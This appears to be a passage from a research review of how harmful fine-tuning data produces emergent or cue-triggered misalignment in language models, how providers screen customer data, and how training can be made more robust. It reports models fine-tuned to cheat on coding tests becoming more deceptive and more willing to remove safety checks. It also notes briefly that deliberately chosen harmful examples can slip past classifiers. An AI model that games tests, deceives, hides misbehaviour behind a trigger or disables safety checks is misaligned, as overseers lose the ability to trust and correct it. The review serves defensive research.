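The OpenAI team also looked for changes inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The team trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations x of one layer as a sum of recognisable parts:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and zᵢ is how active that feature is. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features but could use only 64 for each token. This limit encourages features that stand for something specific, such as sarcasm.

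To find the features behind the misalignment, the team ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and calculated, for every feature,

Δᵢ = average zᵢ after fine-tuning − average zᵢ before.

A feature could become more active without causing misalignment, so they tested the 1,000 features with the largest increases by steering. They added a multiple of dᵢ to the original model's activations while it answered, and checked whether its answers became malicious. For the most promising features, they used the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. They also subtracted the features from misaligned models' activations to see whether the misalignment went away.

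Ten features passed, and the team called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that have the model play such a character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones.

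In the mixtures for both code and health advice, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active when 5% of the examples (300) were incorrect, even though the misalignment score was still 0%. So the incorrect examples changed the models at a share well below the one needed to affect their scores on the 44 questions.

That does not prove that the 5% models would have misbehaved elsewhere, since the team did not test them on prompts resembling the bad data. Another of the team's experiments suggests they might have. Like the 5% models, GPT-4o models trained to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the 44 questions and had a more active toxic persona feature. On other tests, they were more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

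The feature also helps explain why narrow data has such broad effects. When the team added it to the original model, the loss fell on every incorrect-advice dataset and rose on almost all the correct ones. Training can therefore easily make the incorrect answers more probable by strengthening a general bad character, which then shows up in other conversations. Training on correct answers should weaken that character.

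### Fish recipes and Python strings

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether models fine-tuned on diluted harmful data misbehave on prompts that resemble that data. In the first experiment, they generated recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient or another danger, and normal recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30% of the recipes were harmful. Only the fish and seafood recipes were harmful, so the type of dish perfectly predicted which kind of recipe to give.

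They then asked each model eight open-ended questions in two versions, one generic and one with a fishing or sea theme. The table shows three of these pairs for GPT-4o when 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

| Generic question | Misaligned | Themed version | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
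| Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so it would have passed two standard checks. However, the rates are low and imprecise. The team sampled 100 answers per question, so each rate may be based on fewer than ten bad answers.

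Misalignment on the themed questions rose with the harmful share in both models. The misalignment was less completely hidden in GPT-4.1, which already gave some misaligned answers to generic questions at a harmful share of 10%, and more at 30%.

The second experiment diluted the insecure code from the original discovery with benign data that looked nothing like code, namely everyday requests with helpful answers written by GPT-4.1. The team asked the standard questions twice, once on their own and once with a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions were still about matters such as boredom or dinner guests, so only the format resembled the insecure-code examples. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with this system prompt.

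| Insecure share | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, GPT-4o looked safe even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. With the prompt, more than a fifth of its answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and raising that share to 90% added less than three percentage points. Most of the rise therefore happens below 20%. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers with the coding prompt, though Dubiński and colleagues show the rate at that share only in a plot.

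Putting the questions inside a web-application template also triggered the behaviour, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a weaker effect. The researchers found the same pattern in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

The average rate of misaligned answers over the eight questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rates on some individual questions did not. When the team offered GPT-4o one wish, the rate under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share and then fell as they added more insecure code. On other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above some share. To rule out noise, they trained six models instead of three at shares of 20, 50 and 90%, and the 95% confidence intervals at the peak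 and the trough did not overlap. They have no detailed explanation for this. Removing some of the bad examples from a dataset could therefore make a model worse on particular questions even as it improves on average.

### Benign data after the bad data

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on benign chat. After 10,000 benign examples, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The remaining misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

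Training on the two kinds of data in separate stages reduced misalignment far more than mixing them did. The 6,000 insecure-code examples made up 37.5% of the training data across the two stages, whereas a share of only 20% in a mixture left a misalignment rate of 22.3%. Souly and colleagues similarly found that later clean training weakened backdoors. A plausible reason is that the harmful examples in a mixture keep reinforcing the behaviour until training ends.

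Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had reported even faster repair. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% on their 44 questions. Those questions contain no coding cue, so the result does not show whether the model would still have misbehaved if a prompt had included one.

### The cue or the dilution?

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data shifts the model's general tendencies, which causes misalignment everywhere, and also teaches tendencies tied to features of the training prompts, such as code templates. Benign chat opposes the general shift, because a malicious answer to an everyday question would raise the loss on that data. It has little effect on how the model responds to code templates, because the chat contains none. Benign data without a trigger did little against the backdoors in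 Souly and colleagues' experiments for the same reason.

If that is right, a clear enough cue might hide the misalignment without any benign data. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by fine-tuning three open models on bad medical advice, with a distinctive formatting instruction in every request. With no benign examples, the models gave misaligned answers 12.2 to 22.8% of the time when test questions included the instruction, but 0 to 1.0% of the time when they did not. Models trained on bad advice without the instruction gave misaligned answers to 9.5 to 23.5% of ordinary questions. Adding benign medical examples hardly changed the results.

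The experiment shows that a cue can be sufficient, but it is a weak test of whether the amount of benign data matters. Saxena had 1,247 harmful examples and 423 benign ones, so even the mixture with the most benign data was only about 25% benign. The cue was also less effective in other subjects. With risky financial advice, the models still misbehaved on 6 to 16% of questions without the cue.

Dilution probably helps hide the misalignment when the cue is less distinctive. Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original experiment, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time without any coding cue. In their own mixtures, making 10% of the data benign chat brought that rate below 0.4%.

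Adding ordinary chat data does not always hide misalignment. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat data to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced the trained models' misbehaviour only slightly, if at all. Bad advice already resembles chat, which makes the two harder for a model to distinguish. This could explain the different result, but the experiments also used different models and proportions.

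### Why refusals fail at smaller shares

Refusals weaken at much smaller shares of harmful examples than the 25 to 75% at which broad misalignment appeared. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, mixtures with 1% harmful examples substantially raised jailbreak success. Three differences between the experiments probably all contribute to this gap.

The two kinds of test differ in how close they are to the training data. A model trained to answer some harmful requests is tested on others, while a model trained on insecure code is tested on questions about dinner parties. Tests closer to the bad data give lower thresholds here too, as the early rise in insecure code and dangerous financial advice shows.

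The benign data also differs. When OpenAI's researchers lowered the incorrect share, they put in correct answers to the same kinds of question, which directly counteract the incorrect ones. In the refusal experiments, the benign examples are mostly film reviews or maths problems, which do little to counteract the harmful ones. A fairer comparison is with Qi and colleagues' half-and-half mixture of harmful and safety examples, which still left GPT-3.5 Turbo with a harmfulness rate of 23.0%. Ouyang and colleagues found a rate of 0% with half their financial advice incorrect, so the type of benign data cannot fully explain the difference.

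Finally, the standard questions for emergent misalignment leave out the cue that distinguishes the harmful training examples from the benign ones. Every refusal test includes this cue, because harmful requests are what set the harmful examples apart from film reviews. The coding prompt restores the equivalent cue for insecure code. With that prompt, GPT-4o misbehaved when insecure code made up 5% of the training data and reached most of its maximum rate of misbehavior by 20%, which looks much more like the curves for lost refusals.

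The missing cue is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because Dubiński and colleagues changed only the system prompt and kept the fine-tuned model and the questions the same. It can't explain why incorrect health advice caused misalignment at 25% and insecure code only at 75%. The OpenAI team used the same 44 questions for both, so that difference must come from the training data. No one has tested that team's diluted models with prompts resembling their training data to see whether the apparent thresholds of 25% and 75% hold.

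A score of zero on a few questions is weak evidence. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, such as 100 answers to each of eight questions, the true rate on those questions is probably below 0.4%, but the rate on other questions could be higher. Domingues and colleagues point out that measured rates also depend on the judge and cut-offs used. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, but it leaves out items on the subject of the training data to isolate effects outside that subject, and the omitted items are often the prompts most likely to contain a cue.

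### What dilution achieves

Dilution does reduce the total amount of misbehaviour, and how much depends on how often users' prompts contain the cue. If a fraction f of prompts contain it, the overall rate is

f × (rate with the cue) + (1 − f) × (rate without it).

GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with a coding cue and at most 0.4% of the time without one. In the original experiment, which used pure insecure code, the rates were about 65% and 20%. If one prompt in 100 resembles code, as might happen in a general chat product, the overall rate is about 20% for pure insecure code and 0.6% for the diluted mixture, so dilution would remove nearly all of the misbehaviour. For a coding assistant where 90% of prompts resemble code, dilution would reduce the rate from about 60% to 20%. Real rates would be lower in every case, because researchers choose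 these questions to provoke bad answers.

The experiments are also small and artificial. Language models wrote most of the bad answers, so the errors are more consistent and often more blatant than the mistakes in a real company's files. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad data that people had written, including insecure functions from public code and wrong answers to maths questions. The model quickly became incoherent, but versions that were still mostly coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The toxic persona feature was not very active either. Natural errors may therefore be less likely to cause broad misalignment than these mixtures suggest.

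Real datasets, however, often combine files from several teams or suppliers, each with its own format and style, which could make conditional misalignment more likely. If the bad examples all come from one supplier, that supplier's style may become the cue for misaligned behavior. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, came closer to this situation by inserting bad examples into two real collections of training conversations at shares of 10, 25 and 50%. They measured the damage with multiple-choice questions, but the results again depended on the test. Removing suspicious examples from one collection usually improved the multiple-choice results but made little difference in simulated open-ended conversations.

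None of these mixtures separates the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share. We therefore don't know whether the 300 incorrect examples that raised the toxic persona feature would still raise it in a much larger dataset, or whether they would cause misbehaviour that appears only with a cue.

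## Screening customer data by sampling and by per-example moderation

A company that trains models on customers' data can check it for harmful examples before training. In a sampling review, people read a random subset of the file. In per-example moderation, a classifier checks every example separately. A sampling review easily finds a problem in a file with hundreds of harmful examples, but usually misses it when only ten of 10,000 examples are harmful. A classifier may flag most of those ten, along with a much larger number of harmless examples, so the outcome depends on what the company does with the flagged examples.

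### What the main services check

Microsoft gives the clearest account of its screening. Before training, its service checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it detects harmful content above a set severity level, Microsoft stops the job, names the categories and charges nothing. The page describing this check does not give the severity level or explain whether one example above it is enough to stop the job. Microsoft's *Transparency note*, which covers models as recent as GPT-5.4, adds that customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have custom filter settings for finished models. Safety-trained models also refuse requests outside these four categories, such as help with fraud, so a file could pass the check and still weaken a model's refusals.

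OpenAI announced in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* (2023) that it screens fine-tuning data with its Moderation API, a classifier that developers can also use themselves, and a second system based on GPT-4. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, customers quote a later rejection message that gives two possible reasons: the file "contains too many examples" that violate the usage policies, or it is intended to make the model produce outputs that do. The first reason is a job-level threshold, but the message does not give the limit or indicate whether it is a number or a share.

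For images, OpenAI removes the offending material instead of rejecting the whole file. According to its *Vision fine-tuning* guide, the company does not train on images that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives less detail. Its *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error customers see when "automated tests" find material that may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS tells them to check their data against Anthropic's usage policies and contact support if the problem continues. Google's service drops individual examples and reports why, but the reasons Google Cloud lists concern format, such as too many tokens or an invalid image. Google may also screen for harm without describing it there.

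OpenAI's fine-tuning service has been closed to new customers since May 2026, but those of Google, AWS and Microsoft appear to be open. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* and an AWS guide to preparing data for its Nova 2 models were both online in 2026, though an online guide is weaker evidence than a statement that the service accepts new customers. In December 2025, Microsoft's requirements for fine-tuning included an Azure subscription, which anyone can open for free.

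The checks these companies describe are automatic. Manual review of a sample is probably more common at firms that fine-tune a model on their own records, or on those of a few clients who have agreed to let the firm's staff read them.

### The chance of finding a harmful example

Suppose a reviewer draws n examples at random from a file of N, of which k are harmful. Each harmful example has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and 1 − n/N of being left out. The chance that the sample leaves out all k is about (1 − n/N)^k, so

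chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

The formula treats the harmful examples as independent. The exact chance of sampling at least one is slightly higher, because if one harmful example is left out, all n sampled examples must come from the other N − 1.

With ten harmful examples in 10,000, reading 500 gives a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. To find how many examples the reviewer must read for 95% certainty, set the chance of missing everything to 0.05 and solve for n:

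n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

The table applies both formulas to a file of 10,000.

| Harmful examples in 10,000 | Chance of finding one by reading 500 | Examples to read for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 40% | 2,590 |
| 25 | 72% | 1,130 |
| 50 | 92% | 580 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 295 |

At one minute per example, reading 295 takes about five hours and reading 2,590 takes about 43.

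Finding nothing harmful in a sample is therefore only mildly reassuring. If a reviewer reads 500 of 10,000 examples and finds nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on the number of harmful examples in the file is about 58. For a file of 100,000, the limit after reading 500 examples is nearly 600. Both limits are higher than the number of harmful examples that did damage in several of the experiments.

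Reviewers can also miss harmful examples that they read. If a reviewer recognises a harmful example with probability r, the chance of finding any particular one falls from n/N to r × n/N. At r = 0.8, the sample needed when a file contains ten harmful examples rises from 2,590 to about 3,240. A lone harmful example has a 20% chance of being missed even if the reviewer reads the whole file.

The formula also requires a random sample. Accidental contamination probably comes in clumps, for instance from one of many forums that a company copied. Clumping does not affect a random sample of individual examples, but it can make a shortcut such as reading the first 500 lines unreliable. Taking an equal number from each source does not help much. Suppose the file combines 50 sources of 200 examples and all ten harmful ones come from a single source. Reading ten examples from each source takes 500 readings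 and has only about a 40% chance of finding a harmful one. A reviewer who has a reason to suspect that source can read all of it and find all ten with 200 readings.

Finding one harmful example in a sample gives only a rough estimate of how many the file contains. One in a sample of 500 suggests about 20 in a file of 10,000, but the 95% range is one to about 110. A 5% sample contains on average only 5% of the file's harmful examples, so deleting the ones found there does little to clean the file. Sampling can show that a file needs further work, but someone then has to check the rest of the file or reject it.

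### How the reading grows with the file

How many examples a reviewer must read in a large file depends on whether they are looking for a dangerous share of harmful examples or a dangerous number of them. The next table gives the number to read for 95% certainty in each case.

| File size | To detect a 1% harmful share | To detect 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 260 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 295 | 295 |
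| 100,000 | 300 | 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 29,500 |

If a fixed share p of the examples is harmful, the number a reviewer has to read levels off at about 3/p as the file grows. Opinion polls can use samples of similar size for small and large countries for the same reason. If the file instead contains a fixed number k of harmful examples, the reviewer has to read a fixed fraction of it, about 3/k once k is large, so ten times as much data requires ten times as much reading.

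The experiments with a fixed number of epochs suggest that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the dataset, which makes sampling less practical for large datasets. In the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, 20 harmful examples had almost as much effect in 100,000 examples as in 1,000. To be 95% sure of finding at least one of the 20, a reviewer would need to read about 140 examples from the smaller dataset or about 13,900 from the larger one. At a minute per example, the smaller dataset would take a little over two hours and the larger one almost six working weeks.

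Many fine-tuning files are small enough to read in full, so sampling is unnecessary. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 well-made examples, which a reviewer can read in under an hour. For fine-tuning on images, OpenAI allows up to 50,000 examples with images in a file. If ten examples in a file of 50,000 were harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 12,900 randomly chosen examples to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

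### Checking every example with a classifier

A classifier can check the whole file at little cost, but it makes two kinds of error. It misses some harmful examples and flags some benign ones. Let d be its detection rate, the fraction of harmful examples it flags, and a its false-alarm rate, the fraction of benign examples it flags. On average it produces

true flags = d × k and false flags = a × (N − k).

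As an illustration, suppose a classifier detects 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. In a file of 10,000 examples, ten of them harmful, it would flag nine harmful examples and about 100 benign ones. Only about one flag in 12 would be correct, even though the classifier judges about 99% of all examples correctly.

The table shows how the flags change with the number of harmful examples.

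| Harmful examples in 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Harmful examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% | 50 |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but its flags are less likely to be correct at the top of the table. Nearly all the examples there are benign, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

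### Rejecting a file with too many flags

A job-level threshold uses only the number of flags. At the rates above, a clean file of 10,000 examples produces 100 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about ten. If ten of the examples are harmful, the average rises to 109, which is well within the normal range for clean files.

Suppose the provider rejects any file with 117 or more flags, a limit that about 5% of clean files would reach by chance. It would then reject about 22% of files with ten harmful examples. The other 78% would go to training with all ten still in them. A lower limit would catch more of the files with harmful examples but also reject more clean ones.

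The threshold becomes reliable as the number of harmful examples grows. In each row of the next table, the threshold is set so that the provider rejects about 5% of clean files. The third column gives the number of harmful examples at which the provider rejects 95% of contaminated files.

| File size | Average flags in a clean file | Harmful examples for 95% rejection | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|
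| 1,000 | 10 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 37 | 0.37% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 116 | 0.12% |

The third column grows roughly with the square root of the file size, because chance variation in the number of false flags does. As files grow, a job-level threshold therefore gets better at detecting a given share of harmful examples but worse at detecting a given number. Under a cruder rule, such as rejecting any file with more than 2% of its examples flagged, the number of harmful examples let through grows faster, in proportion to file size, from about 112 in a file of 10,000 to about 1,120 in a file of 100,000.

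These calculations assume that the provider knows the false-alarm rate for each customer's data, but the rate probably varies a great deal by subject. If it is 2% for a hospital's records, a clean file will produce about 200 flags, and the provider will almost certainly reject it. If it is 0.5% for a shop's product descriptions, a clean file will produce only 50 flags, and the shop's file could contain more than 70 harmful examples before it would usually reach the limit of 117 flags. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate can easily outweigh the chance variation in the table.

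Customers' complaints are consistent with this. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse reported that OpenAI had rejected the file, which contained some crude language, although the same task had run on GPT-3.5. OpenAI also rejected a public benchmark of political tweets. Another customer used the Moderation API to find and remove 17 flagged examples out of 900, but OpenAI still rejected the rest. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer whose file for GPT-4.1 mini was rejected had found no flagged entries in it with OpenAI's public moderation model.

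No outsider can check those files, and customers whose jobs run smoothly have no reason to post, so the complaints suggest that OpenAI wrongly rejects some files but cannot show how often. They also suggest that its screening of training files works differently from the public tool or is stricter. The second reason in the rejection message, which concerns what the whole file would teach the model, may explain some of these cases.

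A vague rejection makes honest mistakes hard to fix. An older OpenAI message, quoted by a customer in *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content*, named the category of harm and told the customer to find the flagged examples with the Moderation API and remove them. OpenAI's later message names no category. Microsoft's messages can be more specific. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025; "RAI" stands for responsible AI) quotes one that lists 70 violations for violence and has a field for sample line numbers. Specific messages help an honest customer repair a file, but a dishonest customer can use them to learn about the filter, which may be why OpenAI's messages became less specific.

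### Deleting the flagged examples

A provider can also delete the examples the classifier flags and train on the rest. With ten harmful examples in 10,000, deletion removes nine of them, along with about 100 good examples. If a file has k harmful examples and the classifier detects a fraction d of them, k × (1 − d) remain on average, regardless of the file's size. The false-alarm rate affects only how many good examples are lost.

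Losing 1% of the benign data should usually have little effect on performance, since in *GradShield* a model learned to summarise about as well from 100 dialogues as from 900. If losing 100 examples does matter, someone can read the 109 flagged examples and delete only the harmful ones, which takes less than two hours at a minute each.

The table compares four procedures on this file. A rejected file counts as contributing no harmful examples to training, and human readers are assumed to make no mistakes.

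| Procedure | Harmful examples that reach training, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read 500 at random and reject the file if any are harmful | 6.0 | 500 readings |
| Reject the file at 117 or more flags | 7.8 | About 5% of clean files rejected |
| Delete every flagged example | 1 | About 100 benign examples lost |
| Read the flagged examples and delete the harmful ones | 1 | About 109 readings |

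By reading only the flagged examples, reviewers find nine of the ten harmful ones with about a fifth as many readings as the random sample in the first row requires. They would find an average of only 0.5 harmful examples in that random sample.

A threshold is still useful for heavily contaminated files. If 1,000 of a file's 10,000 examples were harmful, deletion would leave about 100 of them, as many as in the highest dose Bowen and colleagues tested. But that file would produce about 990 flags, so any sensible threshold would reject it. If the provider rejects files with 117 or more flags and deletes the flagged examples from the others, a contaminated file has a good chance of acceptance only if it starts with fewer than 37 harmful examples, and deletion leaves fewer than four of those on average. With a detection rate of 50% instead of 90%, the limit on harmful examples at the start rises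 to about 70, and deletion leaves up to about 35 on average.

The remaining one to four harmful examples would probably do little damage, though no experiment in the earlier sections tested so few in a file of this size. The smallest non-zero share that Bowen and colleagues tested was 25 examples in 5,000. Deleting harmful examples also doesn't prevent damage from ordinary benign data.

An average of one remaining harmful example per file also understates the risk for some files. If the classifier's errors are independent, it catches all ten harmful examples only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and usually misses one or two. But accidental examples from one source may share a language or style that the classifier handles badly. In the extreme case, it catches all ten in 90% of contaminated files and none in the other 10%, so those files go to training with all their harmful examples while the average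 stays at one.

False alarms also affect some customers more than others. The customer in *Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on hateful content* wanted to train a model to answer hate speech with counterspeech, so every example contained hateful text. Removing the flagged examples would have made the project impossible. Ayala had a similar objection, because the organisation needed the flagged lines for a classifier it was building.

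Deleting flagged examples can remove safety examples that protect the model. These pair a harmful request with a refusal, so a classifier that scores only the request will flag them. If a file contains ten harmful examples and 100 safety examples, screening with such a classifier may delete most of both, leaving fewer refusals to counteract any harmful examples it missed. The classifier should therefore score the request and answer together.

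The arithmetic above assumes that harmful examples are in the data by accident. A customer who adds them on purpose can choose ones that the classifier handles badly, so a detection rate measured on ordinary harmful text does not apply. In published tests, including those by Bowen and colleagues, files with a small harmful share have passed commercial screening. A classifier that judges one example at a time also misses some harm, and *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an entire harmful dataset can appear innocuous.

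### What measured error rates would change

Providers need measured rates to use any of these formulas, but Microsoft's description of its data check includes neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The experiments in earlier sections allow rough limits on the detection rate of one public tool and the false-alarm rate of another.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. GPT-4 gave 88.8% of the resulting model's answers the worst grade, but OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3%. Even if every flagged answer had the worst grade, the tool detected only about 12% of the answers with that grade (10.3 ÷ 88.8). At that rate, deleting flagged examples from a dataset would remove about one in ten harmful examples. The tool is old and was built mainly to detect toxic language, so this result is weak evidence about current classifiers. It does show how low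 a detection rate can be when the classifier's definition of harm differs from the provider's.

In Wang and colleagues' 2026 work on safety offset learning, Llama Guard flagged 0.6% of the ordinary Alpaca examples. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-alarm rate on that data was at most about 0.6%, or 60 false flags in a file of 10,000. The rate could be much higher on medical or legal data.

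Lowering the false-alarm rate makes a job-level threshold much more effective. If a classifier detects 99% of harmful examples and falsely flags 0.1% of benign ones, a clean file of 10,000 examples produces about ten flags, and a file with ten harmful examples produces about 20. Rejecting files with 16 or more flags would reject about 5% of clean files and 93% of contaminated ones, compared with 22% of contaminated files under the original rates. Deleting flagged examples would also work better, leaving an average of 0.1 harmful examples in the contaminated file instead of one.

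Two classifiers can help, depending on how the provider combines them. Suppose each detects 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones, and their errors are independent. Flagging every example that either classifier flags raises detection to 99% but roughly doubles the false alarms, to about 200 per 10,000 benign examples. Flagging only the examples that both flag lowers detection to 81% but reduces false alarms to about one per 10,000. The gain from either rule would be smaller in practice because real classifiers tend to make errors on the same examples. The first rule is better suited to deleting flagged examples, and the second to applying a threshold. OpenAI described two systems in its 2023 announcement but not how it combined their results.

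A provider can measure the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates itself. To measure detection, it can add known harmful examples to a copy of a clean file and count how many the classifier flags. With about 400 such examples, it could measure a rate near 90% to within three percentage points. Measuring a false-alarm rate near 1% to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 benign examples, preferably on the same subject as the customer's data. The harmful examples need to be chosen just as carefully, because blatant ones would make the classifier look better than it is.

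Privacy rules can make it harder to measure screening errors. Microsoft runs its evaluations in private workspaces and does not store training data in connection with them. This protects customers, but a company that keeps no rejected files cannot check later how many were harmless.

### How much harm ordinary data contains

The base rate, the share of harmful examples in ordinary files, determines how often any of these checks has something to find. The 0.6% flag rate for Alpaca is a starting point, but it mixes true flags with false ones. If the true harmful share is p, the flag rate f is

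f = d × p + a × (1 − p), so p = (f − a) ÷ (d − a).

With f at 0.6% and d at 90%, the answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated harmful share | Harmful examples in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67% | 67 |
| 0.3% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 0.5% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.6% | 0% | 0 |

The same measurement is consistent with a clean dataset and with one that is 0.67% harmful. If the classifier detects only 50% of harmful examples, the upper estimate rises to 1.2%. Reading the flagged examples would narrow the range considerably by showing how many flags were correct.

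Alpaca is also an imperfect guide to a company's own files. A language model wrote Alpaca's answers, whereas customer-service logs contain whatever people typed. Those logs probably include more harmful requests, but pairs in which staff refused them are closer to safety examples. The dangerous files are those in which someone, or an earlier model without good safety training, complied.

Measuring the base rate by reading random examples takes a lot of reading, as a sampling review does, because the precision depends on how many harmful examples the reader finds. To measure a share near 0.1% to within about half its value, a reader needs to read about 16,000 examples to find about 16 harmful ones. Reading only the flagged examples takes far less work, but the provider then needs a separately measured detection rate to estimate how many harmful examples the classifier missed.

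## Checks during and after training

If harmful examples get through screening, a provider can still limit the damage by changing the training so that the model learns less from them, or by testing the finished model before the customer uses it. Researchers have tested most changes to training only at harmful shares of 5% or more, which a sampling review would usually catch. One check on finished models has worked at a share as low as 0.5%, but such checks find only the behaviour that their test prompts bring out.

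### Freezing the lower layers

Llama-3.1-8B passes text through 32 layers in sequence. To find out which layers harmful fine-tuning damages, Lee and colleagues ran the original model and a damaged copy on the same prompts, then replaced the copy's internal state at one layer with the original's. Replacing it at layer 12 did not restore refusals, but replacing it at layer 15 did, even though the layers above still had their altered weights. The damage that stopped the model from refusing therefore seemed to be in the lower half of the layers.

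The team then repeated the fine-tuning with the lowest 18 layers frozen, so training could change only the other 14. As a control, they froze the top 18 layers instead. Each dataset had 100 examples, some harmful and the rest ordinary Alpaca requests. The table gives the range of refusal rates over three runs. The original model refused 92 to 96% of the same kind of request.

| Harmful examples in 100 | Ordinary training | Lower layers frozen | Upper layers frozen |
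|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

With five harmful examples, freezing the lower layers preserved most refusals, while freezing the upper ones preserved almost none, so the benefit came from the choice of layers, not just from training fewer weights. Llama Guard also rated far fewer answers unsafe with the lower layers frozen (8 to 16%) than after ordinary training (78 to 94%). The model still learned its task, with its loss on held-out answers falling from 1.94 to about 1.54. Ordinary training lowered the loss to about 1.49, so freezing reduced the improvement by a little over a tenth.

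Freezing the lower layers fails when the dataset contains more harmful examples, because the upper layers can learn to comply too. After training on 100 harmful examples with the lower layers frozen, Llama's refusals came back only when the team restored the internal state at layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved to the upper layers. Five harmful examples are presumably too few to teach the upper layers to comply when the lower layers are frozen. Freezing therefore protects only against accidents, since someone who adds harmful examples on purpose can add more.

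Even when harmful examples are included by accident, the safe limit probably depends on their number, not their share of the dataset. When the dataset contained only harmful examples, freezing also preserved Llama's refusals with five or ten of them, but not with 25. Five harmful examples gave much the same result whether they were 5% of the data or all of it. A 10,000-example file that is 5% harmful contains 500 harmful examples, and freezing had already failed with 100 on all six models in the study. Lee and colleagues describe the safe range as "a few percent harmful by accident", which is true of a file of 100 examples but probably not of a large one.

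The limit also varies between models. With 25 harmful examples and the lower layers frozen, OLMo-2-7B still refused 95 to 98% of requests, while Qwen2.5-14B refused 33 to 60% and Tulu 3, a Llama variant, refused 21 to 52%. In Yi-1.5-9B, freezing the upper layers worked almost as well as freezing the lower ones. A provider would have to test its own model to find the limit.

### Making the model learn less from harmful examples

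Other defences leave all the layers trainable and try to weaken the pull of the harmful examples. In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues use the model's own safety training to decide which examples to trust. For each training example, they compare how probable the model finds the target answer with how probable it finds a standard refusal:

r = log [P(target answer) ÷ P(refusal)].

A safety-trained model should assign a higher probability to a refusal when the request is harmful, so r should be low for harmful examples. Each example's weight in the batch is proportional to exp(r ÷ τ), where the constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ. An example whose r is 3τ higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. The provider also has to prepare the model with safety training that makes its loss on harmful answers less sensitive to small changes in its parameters. At a harmful share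 of 20%, this preparation reduced the harmfulness score from 23.9% to 13.0%, and weighting the examples reduced it further to 4.4%. Additional training to keep refusals probable after some harmful drift reduced it to 1.2%.

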